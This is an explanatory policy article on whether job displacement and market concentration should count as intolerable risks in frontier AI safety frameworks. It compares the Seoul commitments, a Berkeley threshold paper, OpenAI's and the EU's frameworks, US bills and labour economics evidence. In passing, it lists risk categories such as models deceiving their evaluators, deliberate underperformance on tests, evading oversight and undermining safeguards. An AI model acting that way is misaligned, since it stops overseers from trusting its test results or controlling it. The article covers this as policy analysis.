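# Economic disruption from frontier AI as a risk category: defining intolerable effects on jobs and markets

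## What an intolerable AI risk is, and how jobs and markets came to be included

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Governments and developers keep lists of the severe harms these models might cause, usually including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Economic disruption was added later, and its inclusion is less settled. The worry is both that AI will take people's work away faster than they can find other work and that a few firms will come to dominate the markets AI affects.

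Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work or because nobody needs the work any more. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) who are without work, so it leaves out some displaced people. A translator who loses her post to a language model and takes a worse-paid job in a shop a month later has been displaced, but she no longer counts as unemployed. She would also drop out of the unemployment figures if she gave up looking for work.

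The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. It can fall even when everyone keeps their job, if profits grow faster than pay. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market, and it can rise without layoffs. A definition based on only one of these measures will miss harm that appears only in another.

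### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments had secured. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework. Their central promise is to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies must explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would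 cross them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

An intolerable risk is one so severe that development or deployment should not go ahead unless somebody reduces it. The definition matters because calling job loss intolerable, unlike calling it "serious", is a reason to stop under the Seoul commitments. It should also be possible, under those commitments, to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

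The commitments don't list which harms count as intolerable. They mention societal risks only in a promise that companies will prioritise research on them. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds. The severe risks described in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* are help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Company policies had a similar focus. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of what their thresholds cover.

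### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

The Seoul text lets companies define a threshold using model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. For economic harm, the main choice is what the threshold limits.

A capability threshold limits something a model can do. An economic example would be that a model can carry out nine tenths of a payroll clerk's tasks, unaided and to a professional standard. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity, for instance that releasing a model must not carry more than a 1 per cent chance of putting half a million people out of work within two years. An outcome threshold is a measured change in the world, such as a rise of three percentage points in the unemployment rate within a year. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

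Each type of threshold has a weakness. Developers can test a capability before release, but a model's ability to do a job's tasks does not mean that anyone will lose the job. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but it requires a probability that nobody can calculate with much confidence. An outcome threshold can use statistics that governments already publish, but these change only after the harm has begun.

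*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, uses the similar phrase "outcome-based threshold" with a different meaning. There, the threshold concerns whether access to a model would enable a malicious actor to achieve a predefined threat scenario. This is much closer to a capability threshold than to a measurement of the unemployment rate, because it concerns what the model makes possible.

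### How the Berkeley paper widened the list

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give economic harm its own threshold in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the paper in February 2025, around the time of the follow-up summit in Paris. They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality and economic loss, or of an unwelcome change in values and social norms. Such harm may result from deliberate misuse, system failures, unintended consequences at the end of a chain of events, or failures that cascade or coincide.

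The definition therefore includes economic loss, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A model that puts bookkeepers out of work is usually doing what its maker built it to do, so there is no misuse or failure. Only the clause on unintended consequences clearly covers this case, and even that clause fits badly when a customer buys the model to cut staff.

Raman and colleagues did not include economic disruption at first. Their November 2024 draft covered capabilities that malicious users could exploit and left out other unacceptable uses and impacts. They changed their approach after a workshop that December, when the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had just come out. They had come to think that the most probable harms were insidious ones, such as unmitigated workplace automation and large-scale algorithmic discrimination, which would accumulate as AI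 systems spread through critical domains. They also argued that a framework covering only dangerous capabilities sidelines the industry's accountability for slower damage to society.

The February version has eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. Each has a rationale, some evidence and a recommended threshold. The rationale for socioeconomic disruption is that widespread automation of knowledge-intensive or operational jobs could cause sudden shifts in demand for workers or severe displacement, undermining social stability and widening inequality within and between countries.

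Under this threshold, risk becomes intolerable when AI systems are capable of displacing a substantial number of jobs, adequate mitigations such as distributed ownership and basic income plans are absent, and large subpopulations become impoverished as a result, "with no means to subsist".

### The threshold, phrase by phrase

Raman and colleagues call their material a starting point and say that they do not explicitly draw red lines. They expect others to add a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood. Their own samples of fuller thresholds, for misinformation and for automated AI research, leave the quantities as x% and y%. Anyone who wants to use the socioeconomic sentence has to supply the missing number and fill its other gaps.

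The phrase "capable of displacing" describes a capability threshold, but the sentence ends with a result, poverty. A model might be able to do the work of 100,000 clerks on the day of its release, while the poverty, if it comes, arrives years later, after firms have bought the software, reorganised and let people go. An assessor who decides on release day has to forecast that poverty, which turns the sentence into a risk threshold with no stated probability. Waiting for the poverty to appear would make it an outcome threshold, but Raman and colleagues are emphatic that policy should prevent intolerable harms before they occur. The plural "systems" also leaves it unclear whether any one model has crossed the threshold if five rival models each displace a fifth of the clerks.

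"A substantial number of jobs" is given without a figure, territory or period. Territory and period matter because losing 200,000 jobs over twenty years is ordinary turnover in a large economy, while losing that many in one region in one year is a crisis. The paper defines "substantial" as "something greater than detectable", but only when discussing increases in risk over existing tools such as internet search. Applied to employment, that definition would make the threshold depend on the quality of a country's statistics, because good payroll records might reveal a loss of 20,000 jobs that a small household survey would miss. It is also unclear whether new jobs offset the lost ones.

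The mitigations are the oddest part, because they are schemes so large that governments, not AI developers, decide on them. Distributed ownership would give the public a stake in the companies or machines that earn AI's profits, and a basic income is a regular payment to everybody. The mitigations in the Seoul text are things a company can do itself, such as changing how a system behaves or securing the weights of an unreleased model (the learned numbers that make it work). Under the Berkeley wording, a model could become intolerable because a parliament voted down a benefit, even if the model had not changed. That makes it a poor rule for a developer who must make one release decision for dozens of countries, although it is right that the same layoffs hurt more where there is no safety net.

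The phrase "no means to subsist" sets a very high threshold. Unemployment of 20 per cent would not meet it if benefits covered food and rent, though few people would call that level of unemployment tolerable. It is also unclear how many people must be destitute. In the same paper, a footnote on discrimination suggests treating groups of more than 5,000 people as large-scale. If an assessor applied that figure to "large subpopulations", destitution in a single small town would be enough.

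Market concentration has no threshold of its own. The rationale mentions global economic structures, but the threshold does not cover firms, prices or market shares, and the reference to distributed ownership is the only hint that who owns the technology might matter. A company could take 95 per cent of a market without crossing the threshold, as long as nobody became destitute.

The evidence is also thin. Of the four sources that Raman and colleagues cite for this category, one is a 2018 Reuters story about an Amazon recruiting tool that showed bias against women, and another is a World Economic Forum article on how the climate crisis hits the poor. Neither is about job displacement. The other two concern AI's consequences for work and society, but the paper takes no figures from them. None of its three case studies, which cover weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation,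 deals with jobs or markets. The misinformation study comes closest, because that harm also builds up through wide use. It combines scores for a model's competence with estimates of how far its output will spread, and recommends stricter limits for sensitive uses such as healthcare. A similar method might work for employment, with adoption by firms replacing spread, but Raman and colleagues don't attempt it.

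### Two assessors and one model

By the paper's own test, a good threshold is specific enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Imagine a country of 30 million workers, 300,000 of whom answer customers' questions by phone and chat. A new model can handle nine in ten of those questions at lower cost. The country pays unemployment benefit for a year and has no basic income.

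One assessor finds that the model crosses the threshold because it can do most of the work and 300,000 jobs is far more than is needed for a change to show in official statistics. The assessor also considers a benefit that stops after twelve months inadequate, since towns that depend on a call centre face destitution once the payments end.

A second assessor looks at the same test results and disagrees, arguing that answering routine questions is only part of the job and that firms may keep their staff for the difficult ones. The assessor adds that one per cent of the workforce is small compared with the number of people who change jobs in a normal year, that twelve months of benefit gives most people time to find other work, and that everyone still has enough to live on.

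The two of them disagree partly about the future, and better forecasting might narrow that disagreement. Even with perfect forecasts, they would still disagree about what "substantial" and "adequate" mean and about when to look, and the sentence allows both readings.

### Labour effects as a systemic risk

A year after the Berkeley paper, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they include labour market effects and risks to human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

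The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept labour. This gives some support for treating job loss as a frontier risk, though Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and set no level at which job loss would be intolerable. Market concentration has no section of its own, and the closest they come to discussing it is a warning that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital.

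Their classification places the cause in the spread of AI through the economy, whereas the Berkeley threshold is based on what systems can do. They report an estimate that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI could do or speed up tasks in a job, not that the job will disappear. They write that it is often difficult to predict whether a particular system will displace workers, complement them or create new openings. If so, testing a model is not enough to judge whether it is "capable of displacing" workers.

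The evidence available up to December 2025 was mixed. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. Other research found that, since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. On one online freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. A separate study of freelance work found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. Economists' forecasts differ partly because economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

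Bengio and colleagues also point out that acting on this risk can be difficult because the applications that threaten workers are often the same ones that raise productivity. Society loses very little when a model refuses to help somebody culture a dangerous pathogen, but withholding a system that does a company's accounts gives up whatever it would have saved.

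## Whether economic disruption belongs in a frontier AI risk framework

OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track offer one way to judge whether job loss belongs in a frontier risk framework. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to meet five criteria to become a "tracked category", which means that the company tests for it before deployment and holds back a dangerous model until safeguards are in place. The three current categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, none of which is economic.

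The criteria date from 15 April 2025 and still seem to be in force. In a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to revise the framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and add no new kinds of harm. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still applied the framework to its next model and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

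### Job loss against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if somebody can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm, and mass job loss meets this criterion. For example, a model could learn to do most of what insurance clerks do. Insurers could then buy it, stop hiring clerks and later cut staff, and the clerks might not find other work at similar pay. Any of these steps might not happen, but this criterion requires only a pathway, not an estimate of its probability.

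The measurability criterion is harder for job loss to meet. It requires OpenAI to be able to run capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm. A developer can test whether a model processes claims as well as a clerk does, but whether clerks then lose their jobs also depends on prices, regulation, managers' habits and customers' tastes. Weapons tests don't fully predict harm either, because a model that could help a novice make a pathogen does no harm until some novice wants to make one. Still, the danger grows as the model becomes more able to help that novice, whereas a better model for clerical work might lower the demand for clerks or raise it. With present methods, job loss fails this criterion, or at best barely meets it because the tests only have to track the "potential" for harm.

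OpenAI also asks that a harm be net new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Recessions have put two million people out of work without any AI, so job losses of that size are not new in themselves. Software that takes over most clerical, legal and programming work in many countries within a few years, at a fraction of the wages, would be new, because no software in 2021 could do that work. To pass this test, a definition therefore has to describe how fast and how broad the displacement is, as well as how many people it affects.

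Job loss does worst on the requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the severe harm at once or that there is no feasible way to put it right. Layoffs spread over months or years, and governments can pay benefits, fund retraining or create public jobs. Job loss therefore seems to clearly fail this requirement, at least if AI displaces workers at the pace of past technologies.

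It is less clear whether a much faster disruption could be remedied. Governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so widespread job losses would reduce the money available for a remedy while increasing the need for it, and a 58-year-old bookkeeper may not have time to start again. OpenAI has also interpreted this criterion broadly. It tracks AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk because a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Those consequences need not be instantaneous. Such an acceleration would also give workers less time to adjust.

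### Whether lost wages count as damage

Severity is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If each displaced worker loses $100,000 over the rest of a career (a round figure for illustration), displacing two million workers would cause $200 billion in losses, enough to count as severe. Two million people are just over one per cent of the US labour force, and ordinary recessions there have put more people than that out of work.

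Small choices change the result considerably. If the $100,000 is spread over twenty years at $5,000 a year, an economist who discounts future money at 3 per cent a year will value it at about $74,000 today. The total then falls to about $149 billion, and the harm no longer clearly runs to "hundreds of billions".

It is also unclear whether lost wages count as damage at all, since much of the money goes to other people. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year. The employer saves $50,000 a year, which it keeps as profit or passes on to customers through lower prices. While the clerk is out of work, she loses $60,000 a year, and society as a whole, including her, loses $10,000 a year. Once she finds a job at $45,000, she is still $15,000 a year worse off, but society as a whole is $35,000 a year better off than before she was replaced.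 (This assumes that her new wage matches the value of her new work, and it leaves out benefits, which only move money from taxpayers to her.) If she finds that job within a year, the economy is ahead by the end of the following year, although she never returns to her old income.

A definition that counts only losses would classify almost every successful technology as causing severe harm. If it subtracted other people's gains, hardly any displacement would qualify, even if it left two million people poorer for life. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether gains should be subtracted. Nobody would subtract the thieves' takings from the damage caused by an AI-assisted bank robbery, but that comparison is of limited use here because theft is a wrong and buying software is not.

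The losses of those made worse off seem a better measure of the harm than the net effect on society, because the gains go to other people unless somebody compensates those who lose. These losses alone don't settle whether the harm is intolerable, since that also depends on what society gains in exchange. Whoever writes a threshold could state both the losses and the net effect, and specify which one it limits.

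Market concentration fits the five criteria less well than job loss does. The developer of the best model could plausibly become the only practical supplier to an industry, or enter the industry itself. But a capability test reveals little about this risk, because dominance depends on how good rivals' products are. Monopolies are also much older than AI, and competition authorities can block mergers or break companies up, though slowly. The harm could be severe. A supplier that overcharged its business customers by $20 billion a year would take $200 billion from them in a decade. However, an overcharge, like a lost wage, is mostly a transfer of money rather than a net loss to the economy.

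### Where OpenAI puts the risks it leaves out

A risk that fails the criteria can still become a "research category". OpenAI uses this label for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm, some of which it can't yet measure rigorously. It promises to work on threat models and tests for them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Job loss would fit fairly well, but it isn't one of the five areas listed, which are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

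OpenAI treats jobs as a matter of public policy rather than as part of its Preparedness Framework. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists "workforce and economic transition" under resilience, separately from frontier model safety. The company had already removed another societal risk, persuasion, from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI can therefore work on a risk that the framework leaves out, but the framework would not oblige it to delay a model because of any finding about jobs, however bad.

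### The European Union's test for systemic risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more room for economic disruption as a risk category. Developers can sign the code as a way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* concerns only the most advanced models and was drafted by independent experts on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

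Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on the model and then to their customers. Mass job displacement easily meets both conditions, since one developer's model can be built into payroll software that ten thousand firms use.

The risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and job loss may not meet this condition. If a free model from two years ago can handle routine customer calls, the people it replaces haven't lost their jobs to frontier AI. Job losses caused by a system that can run a finance department for a week without supervision are more likely to qualify. The Code could therefore cover displacement by the newest models but not the same displacement by cheaper ones.

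Six other characteristics count towards a risk being systemic, but none is required. The verdicts in this table are judgements, and several could have been decided differently.

| Characteristic | Mass job loss | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with model capability | Yes, though cheaper models displace people too | Partly; a lead over rivals matters more than the level reached |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | Yes |
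| Can outpace mitigation | Depends on how quickly firms reorganise | Depends on how quickly customers commit to one supplier |
| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | Yes; lost pay reduces spending and tax receipts | Yes; one supplier's failure could halt a whole industry |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Money can replace income, but not always a career | Often, once firms have rebuilt their systems around one supplier |
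| A few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Weakly; thousands of employers make the decisions | Yes |

The Code differs most from OpenAI's approach in how it treats the number of people who use a model. Under the Code, wide use counts in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but it carries no weight in any of OpenAI's five criteria. AI would displace large numbers of people from their jobs through wide, ordinary use.

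The Code's long list of example risks to consider includes economic security and concentration of power, along with privacy, the environment and animal welfare. The two economic and power terms are imprecise, since economic security might mean a household's income or a country's supply of computer chips, and power can concentrate in a government as well as in a company. The list does not name jobs or market shares.

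The Code gives a stronger status to four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code must treat all four as systemic risks of its model. For each, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

For economic security, the company only has to consider the risk when listing candidates, then decide for itself whether it is systemic. Two companies with similar bookkeeping models could reach different conclusions. One might note that cheaper models can do much the same work, conclude that job loss is not specific to the frontier, and remove it from the list. That company has nothing more to do about jobs until its next review. If the other concludes that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, gather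 evidence, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, monitor the effects after release, and set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or recall a model already on sale.

A company that keeps job loss on its list of risks has more freedom in choosing criteria for it than for cyberattacks. If capability tiers don't suit a risk outside the four the Code specifies, the company can use other criteria, which could include an outcome threshold such as a limit on measured job displacement among the model's business customers. The Code's recitals also support keeping job loss on the list, because under them signatories should take account of current adoption rates, projected forward. But the company has a commercial incentive to remove it, since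 that saves work and rules out having to recall a profitable product over job loss.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers only the four specified risks. It serves as the company's public summary for both the EU Code and Californian law. In it, OpenAI argues that even for manipulation, monitoring after release often does more good than testing a model beforehand. That argument is stronger for job loss, which depends heavily on how customers use the model.

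### Which laws and frameworks count economic harm

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US Senate bill, explicitly includes economic harm among the AI risks to be assessed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, deceptive scheming and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

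The bill is loosely drafted. It sets no threshold for significant erosion, and the word "and", read literally, would require all three to erode together. Erosion is also an odd kind of incident, because no laboratory test can detect a labour market declining, though one might detect a model scheming. These problems matter little so far, because the bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. The economic findings would go into a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, which must assess whether the tested systems could threaten economic competition, "including in labor markets".

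Legisletter's legislation-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. At least one supporter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likes the bill for reasons other than its clause on labour markets. The institute's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill's focus on catastrophic risks and superintelligence and omits that clause from its description of the bill.

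California's governor signed a law with a much narrower definition on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. For a risk to be catastrophic under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also be of a listed kind, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. Job loss does not meet these conditions, because a future salary is not normally property, many separate staffing decisions are not a single incident, and replacing a clerk with software is not a crime.

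An earlier draft was slightly broader. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as covering "damage to rights in money or property", and a lawyer might have argued that pay under a fixed contract was such a right. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the wording had narrowed to property. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses the same narrower phrase. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, referred to rights in money, but it too required either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it.

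Other developers' frameworks had the same focus in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, is broader. It predicts that AI will reshape traditional industries and attitudes to employment and so strain the social order, but it sets no level at which the strain would be too great. Of these texts, only the Berkeley threshold and S. 2938 make labour market harm part of a defined test, and neither gives a number.

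### The arguments for leaving it out

One objection to including economic disruption is that no single model causes the harm. If one developer withholds a bookkeeping system, an insurer can buy a rival's and its clerk loses her job anyway. Frameworks already face this problem with weapons, and OpenAI says that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The problem is worse for jobs because every large developer sells help with office work, while few companies would openly sell help with pathogens. The objection seems right about a promise one company makes alone, but it has much less force against a rule that binds all developers.

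The benefits make the choice harder still, because the same request can be both useful and disruptive. Safeguards against weapons block dangerous requests and allow harmless ones, so biologists can keep using the model. But a request to reconcile a ledger looks the same whether it saves an accountant an hour or helps eliminate her job. The remaining option is to slow deployment. A developer could open a new system to a few firms in an industry before the rest, a form of staged access, which the EU Code lists as an example of a safety measure. That would give workers more time, but it would also delay the system's benefits.

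Opponents of inclusion can also point out that governments already have tools to deal with economic disruption, such as unemployment benefits, training programs, tax cuts and competition law. Voters elect governments and can remove them if they use these tools badly, but they don't elect the AI companies that would decide how many jobs a country can lose.

The main reply is that AI may displace workers too quickly and too widely for existing policies to handle. Unemployment benefit supports people while they look for similar work, which helps less if similar work is disappearing in every firm and region at once. A parliament may need years to create a new benefit, while developers release new models several times a year. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that developers should be responsible for acting, and it depends on displacement being much faster than it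 has been so far.

A long list of risks may also dilute attention. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. People who know how to test whether a model can help with pathogens are unlikely to be labour economists, and a safety team that must report on everything may do its urgent work less well.

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, made nearly the opposite complaint about the first draft of the EU Code. In *EU AI Act* (2024), it argued that the list of risks followed what large developers were already tracking and almost entirely missed the more likely harms, those from careless commercial deployment on a huge scale. It did not discuss jobs, and its examples are product failures, such as faulty AI-written code that causes a global outage. It also thought that independent researchers should lead the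 work on risks, with developers supplying information. These arguments support a longer list of risks, but give little support to a threshold at which a developer must stop.

Some other bodies are now looking ahead to AI's economic effects, though supporters of inclusion sometimes say that none are. CFO Dive reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks AI may be driving the most significant reorganisation of work in generations, and that one proposal in Congress would have the Labor Department publish quarterly reports on AI's effects on the workforce.

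These bodies do lack developers' knowledge of unreleased models. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it told the public eleven days later, while much of the work on the model was still on hold. It did so because cyberattacks are a tracked category with tests and a threshold. A labour ministry gets no such notice about a model that can do most of a payroll clerk's job, because OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to test for that. A duty to test and report would fill this gap without asking a company to decide how much unemployment is too much, and the objections about rival products and lost benefits would hardly apply to it.

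## Which harm to workers the definition should name

A duty to report AI's effects on jobs would have to specify which effects, and the choice can change the count several-fold. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced, by AI or any other cause, from jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them had found work again, which left about 1.1 million without a job. Roughly half a million of those had left the labour force, so they were not officially unemployed. They made up 17.0 per cent of all the displaced men and 14.3 per cent of all the displaced women, according to the Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). The count would therefore be 3.3 million if the definition named displacement,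 1.1 million if it named being without work, and about 600,000 if it named official unemployment.

A definition could name any of seven outcomes, and each of them would sometimes mislead.

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses | A case where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs displaced | Everyone whose post disappears | Pay cuts, and people whom firms never hire | Most of those laid off in a booming city start better jobs within a month |
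| Unemployment | People who look for work and can't find it | People who took worse jobs or gave up | The rate falls because people stop looking |
| People outside the labour force | Those who gave up | Everyone still working or searching | The number rises because more people can afford to retire early |
| Lost earnings | Worse jobs as well as time without work | Illness and anxiety | A 62-year-old happily takes a large redundancy payment and stops working |
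| Poverty | People who can't afford the basics | Large losses that stop short of poverty | An engineer's pay falls from $120,000 to $45,000 |
| Labour share | Income moving from workers to owners | Which workers gain or lose | Profits fall faster than wages in a slump, so the share rises |
| Bargaining power | Workers who accept worse terms because software could replace them | Layoffs at firms where staff had little power anyway | Strikes become rare because workers are afraid, and it looks like contentment |

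Workers' bargaining power, like the labour share, can fall while everybody keeps their job. If an accountancy firm tells its staff that software could do most of their work, they may accept a 10 per cent pay cut, and neither the unemployment rate nor a count of layoffs will change. The fear itself also harms workers. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that workers' anxiety about the labour market rose very sharply in Gallup polls after the 2008 financial crisis, and they consider this a significant harm to a broad part of the population.

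Neither the labour share nor bargaining power would make a good threshold, though. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income, and a recession cuts wages to $57 and profits from $40 to $33. The labour share rises from 60 to 63 per cent although workers are worse off. Bargaining power has no agreed measure. Governments could track both for signs of harm that layoffs don't show, but a definition needs a measure that worsens when workers are harmed.

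### What job loss does to people

Lost earnings have the strongest research behind them, because economists have followed individual workers for decades. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) combined the earnings histories of workers in Pennsylvania with information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms had long-term losses averaging 25 per cent of their earnings per year. The losses began before the workers left, and depended more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry than on age or sex. An earlier working paper (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) reported substantial losses even among workers who found new jobs at similar firms.

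Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study the whole United States. They looked at men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people and who left when that employer was shrinking by at least 30 per cent. They compared these men's earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs that year and the next two.

In the first year, men displaced during an economic expansion lost 25 per cent of their former earnings, and men displaced in a recession lost 39 per cent. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 per cent for the first group and 15 to 20 per cent for the second. Davis and von Wachter also totalled the losses over twenty years, discounted at 5 per cent a year. Men displaced when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of former earnings, and those displaced when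 it was above 8 per cent lost 2.8 years.

These figures may be somewhat too high, since men who keep a job for three years in a row are luckier than average. They also describe long-serving employees in mass layoffs, who have more to lose than most. But the losses are large and persistent for women too, and in all major industries. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. A measure that stops counting when a worker finds a new job would miss most of that loss.

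Job loss also seems to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania employment data to death records. Among long-serving men, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life if that increase lasted. Men's risk of death also rose in Sweden, which has a much stronger safety net. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) covers every workplace that closed there in 1987 and 1988, and reports a 44 per cent increase over the first four years. Benefits may therefore replace much of a person's income without removing the harm.

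Applying these results to office workers is risky. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) found that deaths rose for 15 years in the parts of the United States most exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement. In other downturns, however, a fall in manufacturing employment raised local mortality, while a fall in other employment reduced it. An area's death rate includes everyone who lives there, so displaced office workers might still die sooner even if the overall rate falls. Until researchers study these workers directly, a definition for AI should rely more on evidence about earnings than on evidence about deaths.

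### Why losses are worse in recessions and one-industry towns

People who lose their jobs in a recession compete with many others for few openings. Of the long-serving Americans displaced between 2007 and 2009, only 49 per cent had work in January 2010, compared with 66.1 per cent for the equivalent group in January 2026. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, attributes much of the damage to employers raising their hiring standards for skilled jobs in bad times. A bookkeeper who would have found another bookkeeping job in a good year may have to take warehouse work instead.

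Davis and von Wachter found that earnings recover at about the same pace whether the layoff came in good times or bad, so people who start with a bigger loss stay further behind. People laid off when unemployment is 9 per cent lose 26 per cent of their former earnings in the third year, compared with 18 per cent for those laid off when it is 5 per cent. Unemployment explains only about a fifth of the variation between years.

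This matters for AI because large enough layoffs would themselves weaken the labour market. Suppose 500,000 workers lose their jobs while unemployment is low, and each loses 1.4 years of earnings, for a total of 700,000 years. If 2 million workers lose their jobs and this pushes unemployment above 8 per cent, each might lose 2.8 years of earnings, for a total of 5.6 million years. The total loss would be eight times as large, with only four times as many workers displaced. The figures for long-serving men won't apply to everyone, but a simple count of displaced workers probably understates how much worse a large shock is than a small one.

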